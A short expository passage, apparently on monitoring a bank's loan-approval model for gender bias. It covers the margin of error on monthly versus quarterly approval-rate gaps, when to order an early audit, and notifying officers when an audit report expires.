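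Approval rates are available immediately, so the bank can use them to decide when to order an early audit. With 1,000 applications a month, half of them from women, the gap between women's and men's approval rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. A rise in the gap from 2 points to 6 in one month could easily be chance. With a quarter's data, the margin falls to about 3.5 points, but by then any real bias will have affected applicants for three months. The bank could review a sample of files after the first unusual month and order a full audit if the gap persists.

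When a report expires, the bank should tell its officers and add a notice to the public version. Otherwise an officer who remembers that the model passed may keep trusting it because of a result that no longer applies.
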